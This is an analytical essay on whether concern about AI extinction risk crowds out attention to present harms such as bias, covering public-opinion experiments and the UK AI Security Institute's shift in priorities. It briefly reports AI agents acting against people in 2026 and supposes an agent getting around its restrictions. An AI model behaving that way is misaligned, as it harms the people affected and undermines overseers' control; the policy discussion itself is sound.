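Critics also say that talk of extinction suits AI companies. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who won a 2026 Right Livelihood Award for her work on the harms and hype of AI, said that company leaders avoid discussing faulty products by marketing them as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". She also accused them of lobbying to police themselves so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws. The science writer Philip Ball likewise calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed (*We're all going to die, but not from AI*).

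If officials think of AI mainly as a future danger that scientists must first learn to measure, they have a reason to wait. But someone who loses a job because of a biased system needs a regulator to enforce equality law now. The delay is worst for people with little influence in London or Washington. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes this point about the global South, where misinformation campaigns were doing damage in countries such as Kenya before large language models existed. It accuses wealthy countries of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

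This is a serious argument, but it depends on several claims about cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each one. Investment in AI rose along with talk of extinction, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both. Executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could well distract from present harms, but they might be just as prominent if nobody had mentioned extinction.

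Gebru's charge still partly holds, because a company can exploit a story it didn't start. Annex A had already warned about the industry's commercial interests. But a company's motives don't settle whether the danger is real, since companies can profit from fear of real dangers, as burglar alarm firms do.

Not all of these critics want the warnings to stop. The 2023 signatories said that work on present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". In *AI's existential crisis*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue that if companies warn of existential risk from their own technology, the public that funds it should demand more than promises of economic growth.

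### What 10,800 readers thought

The best direct test of the distraction claim concerns the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted between February and June 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential threats, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

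Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments they also rated how likely it was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The existential headlines raised concern about existential risk by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected views of *immediate* harms, compared with the control group. The P-values are adjusted for the large number of tests, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

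| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 scale | First | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| Capability, 1–5 scale | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1–10 scale | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

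If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the changes would be negative, but only one is. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, a drop of 0.42 that narrowly missed statistical significance. The third experiment was larger and did not repeat the result. Its P-value implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a drop that large. But the third experiment recruited only Americans, while half the people in the second were British, so it can't rule out a drop among British readers.

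Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. In their third experiment, all groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Their first experiment is weak evidence that worrying about one kind of harm increases worry about the other, as *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues, though the effect was weaker when they repeated the experiment.

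Attention to extinction is probably not crowding out concern about present harms, at least among ordinary voters. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write that messages about existential risk have not led to sustained public action. They report that concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health, and they tested such messages on 1,063 people.

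### Concern is free, but budgets are not

Participants in these experiments could rate both kinds of risk ten out of ten, but a minister can't give both the largest share of a budget. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines, whereas officials hear from companies and campaigners for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

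In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for two cyber defence schemes, but only £10 million a year for understanding how AI will change jobs. A union could fairly say that its members came last, but it would be harder to blame concern about extinction, because most of this money protects against hackers and dangerous pathogens, which are already threats.

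The UK's legislative record suggests that attention to extinction has not crowded out present harms. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) began his list of achievements with a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and also cited the announcement of a social media ban for children under 16. The government was then still only exploring whether to legislate on loss of control. Present harms had become the subject of law first, at least where the victims were sympathetic and easy to identify. His list did not include the people in the 2023 letter who had lost jobs or loans because of an algorithm.

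None of this shows what ministers would have done if nobody had talked about extinction. They might have regulated hiring software in 2024, or ignored AI. A better test would be to follow one parliament or one research funder for several years and check whether work on present harms fell after a burst of attention to extinction.

### From Safety Institute to Security Institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute did choose between the two kinds of harm. When it was founded in 2023, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity's complete loss of control of AI. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said it would "not focus on bias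 or freedom of speech".

The table compares the evaluation plans in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) with the 2025 announcement and the research agenda the AI Security Institute published afterwards.

| Subject | 2023 plan | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, under "autonomous systems" |
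| Manipulation and persuasion | Yes | Yes, under "human influence" |
| Fraud, child sexual abuse images and other crime | Partly, as cybercrime | Yes, with a new team |
| Biased outputs and discrimination | Yes | No |
| Privacy | Yes | Not a separate research area |

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start (Fortune, 2025). Neither statement fits well with the 2023 plan, which listed systemic discrimination among the early priorities. Kyle and Hogarth may have been describing the staff's actual work, which could have been narrower than the plan.

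Critics concerned with present harms see the change as a retreat. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said it was unclear whether the government still planned to address such harms anywhere. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the move "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

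The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, focused instead on the UK institute's ties to defence. In *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, Khlaaf (2025) welcomed the possibility that the UK institute might investigate the dangers of military AI, but feared that superficial checks would clear unsafe systems for use. She wanted evaluators to be free from the influence of industry partnerships. The government had announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day it renamed the institute.

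People who worry mainly about extinction had reason to be relieved that the institute kept its work on autonomous systems, but also reason to be concerned that the press release listed weapons, cyberattacks and crime without mentioning loss of control. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) addressed that omission in a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee, writing that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that "we cannot afford to ignore them".

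In the letter, Kyle also assigned the work on bias to his own department, through a competition to find ways of reducing discrimination and a programme on checking that organisations use AI responsibly. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, a ministerial answer to the House of Lords, defended the approach more broadly, saying that existing regulators should handle most AI where people use it, under equality, data protection and other laws.

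That defence works for a lender's scoring system, which may be years old and unrelated to frontier AI. A financial regulator also knows more about loans than the institute does. The defence is weaker when an employer screens applicants with the latest chatbot, because the institute often tests such a model before release, while an equality regulator may see it only after someone complains.

The evidence suggests that concern about extinction did not displace concern about bias. In the speech that accompanied the change, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". Earlier that week, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris. Crime and national security replaced bias as priorities under a minister mainly interested in economic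 growth, though the reason for the change makes little difference to people whom AI systems have discriminated against.

In July 2026, under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, next to the prime minister's staff. Online safety and disinformation went to the culture department, and the Office for Equality and Opportunity left the Cabinet Office for the housing department. Specialists in frontier AI therefore gained easier access to the prime minister, which can shape the agenda even when budgets stay the same, while officials who work on discrimination moved further away.

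### The opposite complaint

Other critics think governments pay too little attention to extinction, because officials prefer to address harms that have already happened. NIST's rule that a risk needs existing evidence is a clear example, as is the absence of a loss-of-control scenario from Britain's national risk register.

Requiring a past event as proof of a danger leads to a predictable error. Suppose experts identify ten new dangers, each with an independent 10% chance of being real. Officials who follow this rule will leave out all ten, and can defend each decision because each danger is probably not real. Yet the chance that at least one is real is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If that one causes irreversible harm, the proof will come too late to prevent it.

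*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, criticises commentators for the same mistake. Its main target is an editorial in the journal *Nature* that asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The paper replies, as its title suggests, that the bigger the possible disaster, the less evidence people should need before they take it seriously. Engineers design smoke alarms this way, accepting that burnt toast will sometimes set them off because an alarm that sounded only once a fire was certain would be useless.

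The published version, *Big bang, low bar*, also objects to a *Washington Post* article that called existential risk from AI "purely hypothetical". The description was accurate in 2023, but it is a poor reason to dismiss the risk, because every kind of disaster is hypothetical before it first happens.

The strongest support for this complaint is that Britain already had tests for loss of control when AI agents later acted against real people and organisations in 2026, because it had funded the work on much weaker evidence. If officials had waited for such an incident before studying the problem, they would have had no tests ready.

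The smoke alarm argument has a limit, though. Like Annex A's warning, it justifies cheap research much more easily than an expensive response.

Governments also do not always favour familiar harms. The institute dropped bias even though Birtwistle could point to biased systems in three countries, and it kept loss of control, which had no precedent on a catastrophic scale. The national risk register leaves out new dangers because emergency planners depend on precedent. The institute tests the abilities of frontier models, so its research leaves out harms that come from how an ordinary employer or police force uses a system. The government did not need to leave out either kind of harm to make room for the other.

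### Harms that add up

Some researchers reject the choice between present harms and existential risk. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates "decisive" risks from "accumulative" ones. A decisive catastrophe is the familiar kind, in which a very capable AI system takes over abruptly. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption weaken society and make one another worse. Eventually a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse, even if no single AI system is superintelligent or has goals of its own.

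*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's AI can magnify other existential risks. For example, disinformation could stop a population from cooperating during a severe pandemic. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) similarly concludes, from 18 months of discussions with specialists, that AI changes the speed and scale of existing dangers, such as nuclear war, and how they interact.

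Smaller harms don't necessarily add up to a catastrophe, because societies also repair damage. A simple model shows what matters:

damage next year = damage this year × (1 − share repaired) + new harm

Suppose AI does 2 points of new harm every year, and society collapses if the total reaches 100. If people repair 20% of the accumulated damage each year, the total levels off at 10 points. If they can repair only 2%, the same yearly harm pushes the total towards 100.

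This suggests that the present harms most relevant to existential risk are those that damage a society's ability to correct its mistakes. Examples include surveillance that frightens journalists and dependence on AI that leaves nobody able to do the work without it. Ordinary fraud mostly falls outside this group because it leaves the police, banks and courts able to respond.

The account has weaknesses. Countries have lived through decades of propaganda and corruption without collapsing, and a collapse, even a permanent one, is not extinction. Nobody has a good estimate of how fast AI harms accumulate or how much of the damage societies repair. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* presents its analysis as a first step and invites researchers to estimate the relative likelihoods. Until they do, almost any campaigner can claim that the harm they care about most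 contributes to the end of civilisation.

The argument for addressing present harms also shouldn't depend on this account. A woman who loses a job offer because of a biased program deserves a remedy whether or not her case makes collapse more likely.

### One reporting system for both

If the two kinds of harm share causes, some measures should help with both, and incident reporting is the best example. In its 2023 plan for the institute, the UK government suggested a clear process for academics and the public to report harms and vulnerabilities in AI systems. The near-miss reporting that ministers said they would explore in October 2026 is a narrower version for organisations.

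A single reporting office could receive a complaint that a chatbot encouraged self-harm and a report that an AI agent got around its restrictions. The office might find that both problems came from the same fault, such as a model ignoring instructions during long tasks. It could then warn hospitals and power companies that use the model before either problem caused a bigger accident.

Reporting is less useful for detecting discrimination, because victims often don't know it happened. An applicant who hears nothing back can't tell whether a person or a program rejected her, or why. Regulators would have to inspect the employer's records or submit matched test applications. Inspectors need a legal right to see how a system works, as do testers of dangerous capabilities.

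### Where the two sides still compete

Some conflicts remain even if everyone accepts that both kinds of harm matter. The first is competition for skilled staff. According to Narayan, the AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical experts. Developers release new models every few weeks, and an expert who spends a fortnight testing one for biased answers can't spend that time testing its hacking skills. In practice the two jobs need partly different people, since a specialist in breaking into networks may know little about discrimination in hiring. The government could therefore expand one team without taking staff from the other, but it would have to pay for both.

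Secrecy is harder to resolve with money. The AI Security Institute says it cannot publish all its methods because the work is sensitive, which is reasonable for tests that involve biological weapons. But people affected by biased systems need openness, because they can't challenge findings they aren't shown. An institute that works closely with the intelligence agencies may be poorly suited to research on discrimination, even if it has the staff.

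Open models create a direct conflict between preventing misuse and allowing independent scrutiny. Independent researchers and small charities can examine an open model for bias without asking the developer's permission, but criminals can just as easily strip out its safeguards. A rule against releasing the most capable models openly would reduce the risk of misuse but leave outside researchers more dependent on the companies they want to check.

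Parliament's time is also limited, and a bill has to define what it covers. A law that applied only to developers of the largest models would be quicker to write and could deal with loss of control, but it would not cover the simple program that a council uses to flag benefit claims. A law on every automated decision would cover that program, but it would affect thousands of organisations and probably take years longer to pass. Ministers could introduce two bills, but they would still have to decide which goes first.
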